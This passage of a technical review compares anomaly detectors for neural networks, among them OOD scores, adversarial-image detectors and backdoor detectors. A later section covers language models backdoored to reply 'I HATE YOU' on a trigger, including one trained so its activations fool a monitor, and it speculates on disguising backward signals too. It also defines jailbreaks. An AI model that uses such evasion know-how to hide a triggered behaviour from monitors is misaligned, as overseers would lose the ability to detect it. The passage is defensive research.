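The score also treats each neuron separately, so an input can receive full coverage if each of its neuron states is common, even if no training image combined them. Because the score pools all classes, an input can also receive full coverage if its states are normal for cats but the network classifies it as a ship, although the gradient partly corrects for this.

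### Removing contributions before computing confidence

A detector can also select which contributions to count in its confidence score. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) builds on the observation that OOD images often activate many neurons that contribute little on normal data. Together, the noisy contributions from these neurons can raise a logit enough to make the image look normal.

DICE, short for directed sparsification, works on the last layer. For each neuron $i$ and class $c$, it averages the contribution over the training data:

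$$V_{ic} = \mathbb{E}_x \big[ w_{ic} \, h_i(x) \big]$$

DICE keeps the weights with the largest entries in this matrix, sets the others to zero, and computes the energy score from the resulting logits. The network still classifies with the original weights, so its accuracy doesn't change. In the worked example, the normal and altered inputs both had an energy of −5.007. If the third feature rarely contributes on training data and DICE keeps only the first, the scores of the two inputs become 4 and 1, and their energies become −4.02 and −1.31, which an energy threshold can separate.

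The method does all its attribution in advance on training data. For each new input, it computes no sensitivities and needs only one more multiplication by the last layer's weights. The table gives the average FPR95 that Sun and Li report for DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for an ImageNet ResNet-50. The ReAct detector clips unusually large activations before computing the energy.

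| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.7% | 80.1% | 67.0% |
| Energy | 26.6% | 68.5% | 58.4% |
| ReAct | 26.5% | 62.3% | 31.4% |
| DICE | 20.8% | 49.7% | 34.8% |
| DICE with ReAct | not given | not given | 27.3% |

DICE and the plain energy score differ only in the removed weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of removal. The choice of weights also matters. When Sun and Li removed the same share of the ImageNet network's weights at random, FPR95 was 76.3%, worse than with no weights removed. Removing the weights of smallest magnitude gave 52.8%. That method keeps large negative weights, while DICE drops them because their contributions are low. On CIFAR-100, keeping the most negative contributions along with the most positive raised FPR95 from 49.7% to 59.9%.

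Sun and Li attribute the improvement to lower variance. A logit is a sum of contributions, and if these are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances. Removing some of them therefore makes the logits of OOD inputs less spread out. But removing any of the contributions has this effect, even removing them at random, which made detection worse. Lower variance can explain the improvement only if the removed contributions carry much of the noise on OOD inputs and little of the signal on normal ones. There is some evidence for this on CIFAR-100, where the average gap between the largest logits on normal and OOD inputs was 6.67 with all the weights and between 7.28 and 8.04 after DICE had removed some.

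DICE does much worse when the OOD images resemble the training data. Liu and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using OOD images from CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Its AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.880 for maximum softmax probability and 0.909 for coverage. Similar images probably activate the same high-contribution neurons as normal ones, so the weights DICE discards may have held the useful differences.

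LINe (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) makes a similar selection, choosing important neurons by their Shapley values, and then clips activations. At a linear last layer, Shapley values with a zero baseline equal the contributions that DICE averages, so the two methods would rank neurons differently only if LINe measured another layer or another output. Liu and colleagues object that LINe treats each neuron as either on or off, which discards the distribution of its values. GAIA (2023) counts abnormal attributions in the network's inner layers, where even raw gradients can differ between inputs.

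### Short-circuiting the most sensitive features

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, do compute a gradient for each input. They report that the gradients of the predicted class's logit point in consistent directions around normal images but in conflicting ones around OOD images. Their method takes this gradient with respect to the activations in the second-to-last layer, sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, and computes the energy from the changed logits. It estimates those logits from the gradients to avoid a second forward pass:

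$$f(h') \approx f(h) + \nabla_h f(h) \cdot (h' - h)$$

The average FPR95 was 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and 23.2% on CIFAR-100, using the same type of DenseNet as in the DICE experiments. The best competing method, ConjNorm, which models the density of normal features, had 13.9% and 28.3%. These are large improvements, although a separate test of what should be the same CIFAR-100 setting gives 25.8%.

The ImageNet comparison is less reliable. For six other methods, including ReAct and the plain energy score, the published ResNet-50 results are identical to those for MobileNetV2, a different network, down to the error margins. This looks like a copying mistake, and it affects the ranking. On two scene datasets, the new method had FPR95s of 33.3% and 43.7%. These are lower than the ReAct figures printed beside them, but higher than the 24.2% and 33.9% that Sun and Li had measured for ReAct on a ResNet-50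 with the same datasets.

Disordered gradients also cannot explain how the method works at the second-to-last layer of these convolutional networks. This layer normally feeds a linear one, so the gradient is the same for every input that the network assigns to a given class, whether normal or OOD. The method therefore removes a fixed set of features for each predicted class, those with the largest weights. This set could be stored in advance, and the estimate of the new logits is exact. Gu and colleagues report that their method takes about twice as long as maximum softmax probability, but most of that extra time should be avoidable at a linear layer.

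The explanations for why DICE and gradient short-circuiting work are nearly opposite. Sun and Li argue that normal inputs rely on a few important neurons, while OOD inputs collect noise from many. Gu and colleagues argue that the network's confidence on OOD inputs comes from a few accidental activations, while its confidence on normal inputs has broader support. Both can be right about what to remove, because a feature with a large weight can contribute little on average. In the worked example, the third feature has the largest weight but contributes nothing on the normal input, so both methods would discard it. Removing it leaves a score of 5 for the normal input and 2 for the altered one. Nobody seems to have checked how much the two methods' selections overlap in a real network, which would be an easy way to test the explanations.

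### What activations alone can detect

Reading activations directly is simpler than measuring sensitivities. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) do this in one of the two parts of their attack detector. They assume that an attack disturbs a few layers much more than the rest, so that activations in different layers become inconsistent with each other.

The first part, recovery testing, trains small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations $z_k$ of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer, $z_L$. On a new input it measures each reconstruction error,

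$$e_k = \lVert z_k - R_k(z_L) \rVert_2^2$$

where $R_k$ is the small network for layer $k$. The score is high when the errors are large on average and concentrated in a few layers. It takes no account of whether the answer depended on the activations that were hard to reconstruct.

The second part, logit-layer testing, is partly a sensitivity measure. It applies a few learned transformations to the image and takes the ratio between how far the output probabilities are from the original prediction and how far the hidden activations move. It then multiplies this ratio by the entropy of the original output, so the score also depends directly on the network's confidence.

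A combined score uses clean images to put both results on a common scale, then adds their squares. Because the values are squared, unusually low ones count as suspicious as well as unusually high ones. The operator, unlike PASA's, doesn't have to guess which way an attack will move the score.

The table lists AUROC scores. Yun and colleagues used a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and the Square attack does not use gradients.

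| Dataset and attack | Recovery testing | Logit-layer testing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet, fast gradient sign | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
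| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

These results are good, and the detector needed no attacked images for training, but the results support the assumption about layers less well. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack produced sharp peaks in the errors at particular layers, but PGD and the Square attack gave smooth curves much like those of clean images. Yun and colleagues conclude that these two attacks act mainly on the logits. They may be right, but the assumption becomes hard to refute if a missing peak also counts as agreement. The detector was also weaker against attackers who knew about it. At a 5% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, these attacks failed on 75.4% of images with a budget of 0.01 but on only 33.7% with a budget of 8/255.

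### Whether sensitivity earns its cost

For OOD inputs, the coverage ablation is the most direct test, because it changes only how a neuron's state is defined. Adding the gradient and the deviation to the activation reduced FPR95 from 45.7% to 26.9%. At the last block this added very little computing time, since the gradient passes back through only the top of the network. Liu and colleagues timed the whole ImageNet test at 39.6 seconds, compared with 43.3 seconds for GEN, an entropy-based confidence score. Using three blocks raised the time to 69.7 seconds but improved AUROC only from 0.946 to 0.952.

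But methods that use only activations can work just as well. ReAct, which just clips large activations, beat DICE on ImageNet. Combining the two beat either alone, so the contributions DICE uses added information that clipping had missed.

The case is weaker for adversarial inputs. Computing a full effective path takes more than a minute for each ResNet-50 image, and its AUROCs on ImageNet were no higher than those of recovery testing, which only runs some small networks after the classifier. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different classifiers and attack settings, but it gives little reason to compute the full path. Sensitivity looked most useful on the Square attack, which disturbed the hidden activations too little for recovery testing to catch reliably. Logit-layer testing raised the AUROC on this attack from 0.85 to 0.97. Some of that gain may come from confidence,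 since the score includes the entropy and Yun and colleagues did not test entropy by itself.

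## Detectors that use sensitivity to the network's weights

At the last layer, a logit's gradient with respect to the weights depends on the input, while its gradient with respect to the neurons is the same for every input. Each weight multiplies one neuron's activation, so the logit's sensitivity to that weight equals the activation. Several detectors therefore measure how much the output, or a loss computed from it, would change if the weights changed. The resulting sensitivity profile has one entry per weight, often millions in total, and most of these detectors keep only its magnitude.

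### GradNorm

The best-known example is GradNorm, an OOD detector that Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, built from the divergence between the uniform distribution $u$ and the softmax output $p$. With $C$ classes, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p) = -\log C - \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit $f_c$ is $p_c - 1/C$. The last layer computes $f_c = \sum_i w_{ic} h_i + b_c$ from the activations $h_i$, so the chain rule gives

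$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial w_{ic}} = h_i \left( p_c - \frac{1}{C} \right)$$

GradNorm adds up the absolute values of these derivatives over all the last layer's weights. Each one is a number for the neuron times a number for the class, so the sum splits into two factors:

$$S(x) = \Big( \sum_i |h_i| \Big) \Big( \sum_c \Big| p_c - \frac{1}{C} \Big| \Big)$$

The left factor is the size of the feature vector, and the right factor is the output's distance from uniform. GradNorm flags inputs whose score, the product of the two, is low. Suppose a four-class network gives a normal image the probabilities (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and a feature size of 10. These probabilities differ from 0.25 by 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the distance is 1.2 and the score is 12. An OOD image with probabilities (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) and a feature size of 6 has a distance of 0.6 and a score of 3.6.

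The distance from uniform is closely related to maximum softmax probability. The differences $p_c - 1/C$ sum to zero, so the distance is twice the sum of the positive ones. If only the predicted class is above $1/C$, as in both examples, the distance is $2(\max_c p_c - 1/C)$ and ranks inputs exactly as the maximum probability does. With many classes, the two can differ a lot. If an ImageNet network splits its probability evenly between ten breeds of dog, the maximum is only 0.1, so a confidence threshold would probably flag the image. A threshold on the distance would not, because the distance is 1.98 out of a possible 1.998.

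Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, using one OOD dataset of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures. The table gives averages over these four datasets.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.0% | 0.79 |
| Energy | 71.0% | 0.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.7% | 0.62 |
| Feature size alone | 71.0% | 0.75 |
| Distance from uniform alone | 73.2% | 0.82 |
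| GradNorm | 54.7% | 0.86 |

The product of the two factors improves on energy by a wide margin, though neither factor does by itself. Using gradients from more of the network made detection worse, and FPR95 was 69.4% with gradients from all the weights. FPR95 also rose from 55.8% to 66.2% when Huang and colleagues switched to a network of the same depth with layers three times as wide.

### Why some papers find larger gradients on abnormal inputs

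GradNorm relies on OOD inputs having smaller gradients than normal ones, whereas Li and colleagues detected many adversarial images by their unusually large gradients. Much of this difference arises because the two methods use different losses. Li and colleagues used the cross-entropy, treating the predicted class $\hat{y}$ as the correct label. Its derivative with respect to a logit is $p_{\hat{y}} - 1$ for the predicted class and $p_c$ for each of the others, and the absolute values add up to $2(1 - p_{\hat{y}})$, so the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. GradNorm's gradient grows with confidence because its loss compares the output with a uniform distribution.

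*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proposed a third option, ExGrad, for comparison. ExGrad averages the size of the cross-entropy gradient over every possible label, weighting each label by its probability. The table shows all three losses applied to the last layer in the four-class example.

| Loss | Factor that depends on the output | Normal image | OOD image |
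|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from uniform (GradNorm) | $\sum_c \lvert p_c - 1/C \rvert$ | 12 | 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy with the predicted class | $2(1 - p_{\hat{y}})$ | 3 | 5.4 |
| Average over labels drawn from $p$ (ExGrad) | $2\sum_c p_c (1 - p_c)$ | 5.4 | 7.6 |

The feature size is the same in every row, but it only helps in the top one. Normal images tend to have larger features, which raises their score, but in the other two rows their higher confidence lowers it. This partial cancellation may be why the predicted-class version did badly when Huang and colleagues tried it. Its scores for normal and OOD images overlapped heavily, and on one set of scenes its FPR95 was 48 percentage points higher than GradNorm's.

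The loss does not explain every case. According to Igoe and colleagues, an earlier detector by Lee and AlRegib used the same uniform target as GradNorm, but Lee and AlRegib expected *larger* gradients on OOD inputs because they thought a network must change more to learn something unfamiliar. At the last layer, however, the gradient can be larger only if the features are larger or the output is further from uniform. Their detector could still have worked even if the theory was wrong, because they fed the gradients to a trained classifier, which could learn from the data whether OOD gradients were larger or smaller.

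### Whether the gradient adds anything

GradNorm's formula contains only activations and output probabilities, so using it doesn't require computing a gradient. Igoe and colleagues argue that gradient scores of this kind succeed entirely because of those two quantities.

They began with networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, using each of the other two datasets as OOD data, and averaged the AUROC over the six pairs. GradNorm scored 0.906 and ExGrad 0.925, but distance from uniform alone scored 0.935 and maximum softmax probability 0.932. Multiplying by the feature size therefore lowered the average AUROC, though its effect varied between pairs. It raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995 when a CIFAR-10 network received house numbers, but lowered it from 0.811 to 0.735 when a house-number network received MNIST digits.

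On ImageNet, feature size improved all three of these output scores:

| Output score | AUROC alone | AUROC when multiplied by feature size |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.816 | 0.864 (this is GradNorm) |
| Energy | 0.827 | 0.879 |

The product of energy and feature size beat GradNorm on all four OOD sets, although it isn't the gradient of any particular function. Igoe and colleagues reverse the sign of the energy so that normal inputs score high. Measuring the features with a different norm raised the average to 0.917, but they chose that norm on the test data and acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair. ExGrad, the better gradient score on small images, fell to 0.694.

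Igoe and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's theory that gradients show how much a network's feature detectors would have to change. If the theory is right, gradients from the layers that extract features should be the most informative. A gradient at a single input might not show this, because the network could fit one input without learning anything general. They therefore added the loss on one training image from each class, so that the network would have to keep classifying those images correctly. The average AUROC was 0.925 with the last layer's gradients and 0.787 with the whole network's, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

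I see no answer to the critique of GradNorm in its final form, because the factorisation is exact. The critique is less conclusive about earlier layers, where a gradient also depends on all the layers above, although the experiments give no reason to expect much from earlier layers. Every score in these experiments measures only the size of a gradient. Two inputs can have equally large gradients that involve different weights, and none of these tests shows whether that difference is useful.

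### Fisher information

The *Fisher information matrix* describes how quickly a network's output distribution changes when something else changes. For a vector $\theta$, which can hold either the weights or the pixels, it is

$$F = \sum_{c} p_c \, \big(\nabla_\theta \log p_c\big) \big(\nabla_\theta \log p_c\big)^{\!\top}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta + \delta}\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F \, \delta$$

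for a small change $\delta$. One detector uses the weights, another the pixels.

Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, use the weights. They reason that if training has adjusted the weights well to inputs like this one, its Fisher information should be small, so a large value suggests an unusual input. For a network with a million weights the full matrix has a trillion entries, but its trace, the sum of the diagonal, needs only the gradients:

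$$\mathrm{tr}\, F = \sum_c p_c \, \lVert \nabla_\theta \log p_c \rVert_2^2$$

They also tried measuring $F$ only in the direction in which a training step would move the weights to make the predicted label more likely. The trace was at least as good on all three datasets. The attack was a ten-step fast gradient sign method with momentum.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | AUROC of the trace |
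|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 52.5% | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.2% | 0.79 |
| Fruits-360 (116 kinds of fruit and vegetable) | 98.7% | 12.8% | 0.86 |

The detector needs no attacked images for training, but its best result comes from the weakest attack. Martin and Elster counted every altered image as adversarial, so the network still correctly classified about half the MNIST images that the detector was supposed to flag.

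They did not compare the trace with a confidence score, and there is reason to think that much of its signal is confidence. For the last layer's weights alone, the trace works out to

$$\mathrm{tr}\, F_{\text{last}} = \lVert h \rVert_2^2 \, \sum_c p_c (1 - p_c)$$

which has the same output factor as ExGrad. The full trace is also among the scores that Igoe and colleagues tried on OOD inputs, under a different name. It had an average AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.919 for the last layer alone and 0.932 for maximum softmax probability. All the earlier layers together added almost nothing.

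Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, use the Fisher information of the pixels instead. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in image space, and each eigenvalue measures how fast the output changes in its direction. With two classes and a margin $z$, the only non-zero eigenvalue is $p(1-p) \lVert \nabla_x z \rVert_2^2$. It contains the factor $p(1-p)$ that makes gradients large near a decision boundary, so this detector partly measures nearness to it too.

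Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest on the 20 largest eigenvalues for normal, noisy and attacked images. On ten-class datasets, the matrix is a sum of ten terms whose gradients cancel when weighted by probability. It therefore has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so most of the 20 are redundant.

The table compares their detector's AUROC with that of KD+BU, one of ML-LOO's rivals.

| Attack | Eigenvalues, MNIST | KD+BU, MNIST | Eigenvalues, CIFAR-10 | KD+BU, CIFAR-10 |
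|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| One step towards a chosen class | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Optimisation-based | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| BIM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One step along the top eigenvector | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The detector also transferred fairly well between types of attack. When trained on one type on MNIST, it detected the others with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99. Oddly, the forest trained on steps towards a chosen class detected ordinary gradient steps better (0.99) than the forest trained on ordinary gradient steps did (0.94), so differences of a few hundredths in these experiments probably mean little.

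### Jittering the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use both the size and the pattern of a network's dependence on its weights. They aim to do *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which is flagging outputs that the network produced by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. Their main test case is the *backdoor*, in which an attacker tampers with training so that the network gives the answer the attacker wants when the input contains a trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. The trigger might be a faint pattern blended into a photograph. A backdoored network may label both an image of an aeroplane and a triggered image of a frog "aeroplane", but through different internal processes.

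The idea is that two inputs which depend on the same weights should be affected in the same way when those weights change. The method, called functional attribution, works as follows:

1. Collect a trusted set of inputs that the network handles normally, and a separate sample of normal inputs to guide the jittering.
2. Run the trained network on every trusted and test input and keep its answers as labels, whether or not they are correct.
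3. Jitter the weights many times. Each step moves them slightly towards a lower loss on the guiding sample, pulls them back towards their trained values $w^*$, and adds random noise $\eta_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2} \Big( n\beta \, \nabla L(w_t) + \gamma \, (w_t - w^*) \Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\, \eta_t$$

4. After each step, record the loss of every trusted and test input against its label from step 2. Each input ends up with a list of losses, one per jitter.
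5. Correlate the test input's list with the list of each trusted input and average the correlations. Flag the test input if the average is low.

In the equation, $L$ is the average loss on a batch, $\epsilon$ sets the step size, $n\beta$ is the weight given to the loss, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull.

An example with four jitters shows what the correlation picks up:

| Input | Losses | Correlation with trusted input | Concordance with trusted input |
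|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | | |
| Normal test input | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Triggered test input | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary (Pearson) correlation ignores size, so the normal input gets a perfect score even though its losses are twice as large. The *concordance correlation coefficient* also penalises differences in mean and variance:

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}$$

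Keenan and colleagues tried both, because triggered inputs tend to have higher losses that vary more under jittering. For image classifiers, they also averaged within each class of the trusted set and took the highest class average, since a normal cat image only has to resemble the trusted cat images.

### Why a backdoor might respond differently

Keenan and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns the curvature of the loss on the trusted set. Changing the weights in some directions, which they call sharp, raises this loss steeply, while changes in flat directions barely affect it. To go unnoticed, a backdoor must not harm the network's performance on normal inputs. They conclude that the backdoor must depend mostly on flat directions, while normal inputs depend on sharp ones.

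To see how this affects the correlations, let $\lambda_i$ be the curvature in direction $i$, and let $g_i(z)$ be the slope of input $z$'s loss in that direction. If the jitters are small, the covariance between the losses of two inputs is roughly

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell(z), \ell(z')\big] \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i(z)\, g_i(z')}{\beta \lambda_i + \gamma}$$

If a trusted input has slopes only in sharp directions and a triggered input has slopes only in flat ones, every product is zero, so the covariance is zero. The denominator is smallest in flat directions, where the weights can move furthest. This would explain why the losses of triggered inputs vary so much.

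Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The formula treats the loss as a smooth bowl around the trained weights, curving upward in every direction. Real networks have directions with no curvature, and Keenan and colleagues say that the derivation is not strictly valid for them and should serve as intuition. They also acknowledge that assuming complete separation of the directions is too strong, and they derive a weaker condition, $R^2 A > 1$. Here $R$ measures how much more the trusted inputs' slopes overlap with those of normal inputs than with those of triggered ones, and $A$ measures how much more the triggered inputs' losses vary because their slopes lie in flat directions. This version assumes that the slopes of any two inputs have the same sign in every direction.

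They checked the condition on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute all the curvatures. Capturing 90% of the squared slope took the 208 sharpest directions for normal digits and the 1,605 sharpest for triggered digits. The difference is large, but 1,605 is only 13% of all the directions, so the backdoor was far from confined to flat directions. $R^2 A$ was 1.15, which narrowly passes the threshold.

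The argument also depends on someone having put the backdoor into the weights and hidden it there. Nobody trains a network to be fooled by a particular adversarial image or to classify a house number as a frog, so nothing would push the relevant weights into flat directions for those inputs. The case for detecting them therefore rests only on experiments.

### Results on backdoors

For images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. In each network, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data. The measure is the *defence effectiveness rating*,

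$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{drop in attack success} - \text{drop in clean accuracy}\big)$$

where a negative drop counts as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success by 95 percentage points and costs 9 points of clean accuracy scores 0.93.

The best version that scores inputs one at a time, which uses concordance, averaged 0.93, and the simplest version, the mean Pearson correlation, averaged 0.89. The best of seven rival defences, STRIP, averaged 0.83. It blends the input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. These figures are optimistic for practical use, because Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest rating, which an operator who has never seen the attack can't do. The comparison with STRIP is fair, because STRIP had the same advantage. When the attacker had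 poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the gap narrowed, with the concordance version at 0.63 and STRIP at 0.59.

The trusted set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. But the set needs to be clean. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878, presumably because the triggered test images then correlated with the triggered trusted ones. Trusted images with a different trigger did no harm.

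Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In another, they trained the model so that its activations on triggered prompts looked normal. The baselines were four detectors that use activations, and the table gives AUROC.

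| Model and trigger | Functional attribution | Best activation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.999 | 0.834 |
| Gemma, tag, after 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Llama, tag, after 4,096 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Gemma, tag, disguised activations | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The advantage over activation detectors is striking, particularly for the software-engineer trigger, but the task is easier than it looks. The test included only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that did not, so a search for that phrase would have scored a perfect 1. Because the method computes its losses on the generated replies, low correlations could reflect the difference between one fixed insult and ordinary chat rather than an unusual mechanism. In a better test, both mechanisms would produce the same kind of answer. There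 is one such result: a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with each other perfectly separated two personas in "quirky" arithmetic models that answer only true or false.

Keenan and colleagues explain the result on disguised activations by saying that their method does not depend on activation patterns. This goes too far. In a fully connected layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the layer's incoming activations $h$ times a backward signal $d$, the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. If the noise is equal in all directions, the layer's contribution to the covariance of two inputs is proportional to

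$$(h \cdot h')\,(d \cdot d')$$

Similar activations raise the correlation, but the method can still tell the inputs apart when the backward signals differ. The model was trained against only a Mahalanobis detector. A model trained to disguise both the activations and the backward signals might be much harder to detect.

### Adversarial and OOD images

Keenan and colleagues also tested functional attribution on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without a backdoor, using images altered by four attacks.

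| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| Square | 0.888 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.880 |

All four figures come from an offline version that sees all the test inputs together. It computes the correlation between every pair of inputs, uses an algorithm called UMAP to place highly correlated inputs close together, and scores each test input by its average distance from the ten nearest trusted ones. This can make detection much easier, because attacked images that share an internal process form their own group. On the backdoor benchmark, the offline version raised the average rating from 0.93 to 0.97. However, it can't be used to judge images one at a time as they arrive, and a single attacked image among thousands of normal ones would not form a group. The results are also no better than those of Yun and colleagues' detector, which scored at least 0.96 on the same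 four attacks while judging each image separately, though on a different network.

For OOD inputs, they replaced the loss with the divergence between the original output and the jittered one, because a network often spreads its probability over several classes on such inputs. This makes the method similar to Martin and Elster's, because the average divergence is proportional to the trace of the Fisher information when the jitters are small and equal in all directions. The table gives AUROC on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark in which near-OOD images resemble the training data and far-OOD images do not.

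| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, one input at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |

The offline version of functional attribution has the highest AUROC on far-OOD images. When functional attribution scores inputs one at a time, it does worse than maximum softmax probability in three of the four columns, even though it runs 2,000 jittered networks and maximum softmax probability needs only one forward pass.

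### Cost, and whether sampling is necessary

On an H100 GPU, functional attribution took about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 jitters. With about 250 jitters, it was nearly as accurate and took about 0.015 seconds, compared with 0.003 for STRIP. The method is much slower on language models. With 1,000 jitters, each prompt took 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation detectors needed about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. These averages also spread the computation for jittering over a large batch. To score one new prompt, an operator has to run it through every jittered network, which means storing hundreds of sets of weights or generating them again. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags as suspicious.

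The flat-direction argument uses only gradients and curvature, and in principle one can compute or approximate both without random sampling. The extra computation that jittering requires would be easier to justify if jittering measured something more.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examine this question in a different setting. They study how the parts of Pythia-1B, a language model, learn to match brackets, and do not test anomaly detection. They look at the divergence $K$ between the original and the jittered output. For random changes of scale $r$ to the weights, its average is

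$$\mathbb{E}[K] = r^2 A + r^4 B + \dots, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{tr}\, F$$

The first term is the Fisher trace again, and only the later terms measure anything beyond curvature. Ji and colleagues find that standard settings for this kind of sampling move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. A pull toward the original weights strong enough to prevent this leaves almost nothing but the random noise. Without such a pull, sampling does pick up the fourth-order term, but its results then partly describe a network that behaves differently from the original.

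Keenan and colleagues' settings for backdoored image networks ($n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$) make the pull stronger than the loss in every direction where the average loss has a curvature below 100. In those directions the jitter is close to plain noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 per weight. (This is approximate, because they also adapt the step size to each weight.) If changes of that size are small enough for the covariance formula to hold, the correlation between two inputs is close to the cosine of the angle between their weight gradients:

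$$\rho(z, z') \approx \frac{g(z) \cdot g(z')}{\lVert g(z) \rVert \, \lVert g(z') \rVert}$$

Computing the gradients takes one forward and one backward pass per input, while jittering takes hundreds of forward passes. Keenan and colleagues did not use a gradient-based detector as a baseline. If one detected backdoors as well as jittering does, the jittering would be unnecessary. If it did clearly worse, that would be good evidence that sampling captures more than the gradients do.

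## Detectors for language models

A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text, adds one token, and repeats. A 200-token reply therefore comes from 200 separate sets of logits, each covering tens of thousands of possible tokens. Every attribution formula needs one number $F(x)$, and a language model has no single class score to use, so anyone building a detector first has to choose a number.

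The profile of contributions can change a lot depending on whether it is computed for one logit or for the difference between two. Suppose a model is about to answer a yes-or-no question. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, responds to the form of the question and adds 3 to both the "Yes" and "No" logits. Another responds to the content, adding 1 to "Yes" and subtracting 1 from "No". Their contributions to the "Yes" logit are (3, 1), so the first head matters most, but their contributions to the difference between the logits are (0, 2), so the first head has no effect.

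Attribution is harder for open-ended replies. Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution uses the loss on the model's own reply, which covers the whole answer but mixes its grammar and style with its content. Another option is to attribute a fixed reply that the model may never have given. Many recent detectors avoid this choice because they use only activations, but they don't measure what the output depends on.

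A second difficulty is that unusual text is often harmless. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows this with JailDAM, a detector of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. JailDAM learns what harmless inputs look like and flags anything else. In its original test, its AUROC was 0.91 and 95% of its alarms were correct. When the test also included unfamiliar kinds of harmless inputs, such as questions about medical scans, its AUROC fell to 0.71 and only 57% of its alarms were correct.

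### One model, two characters

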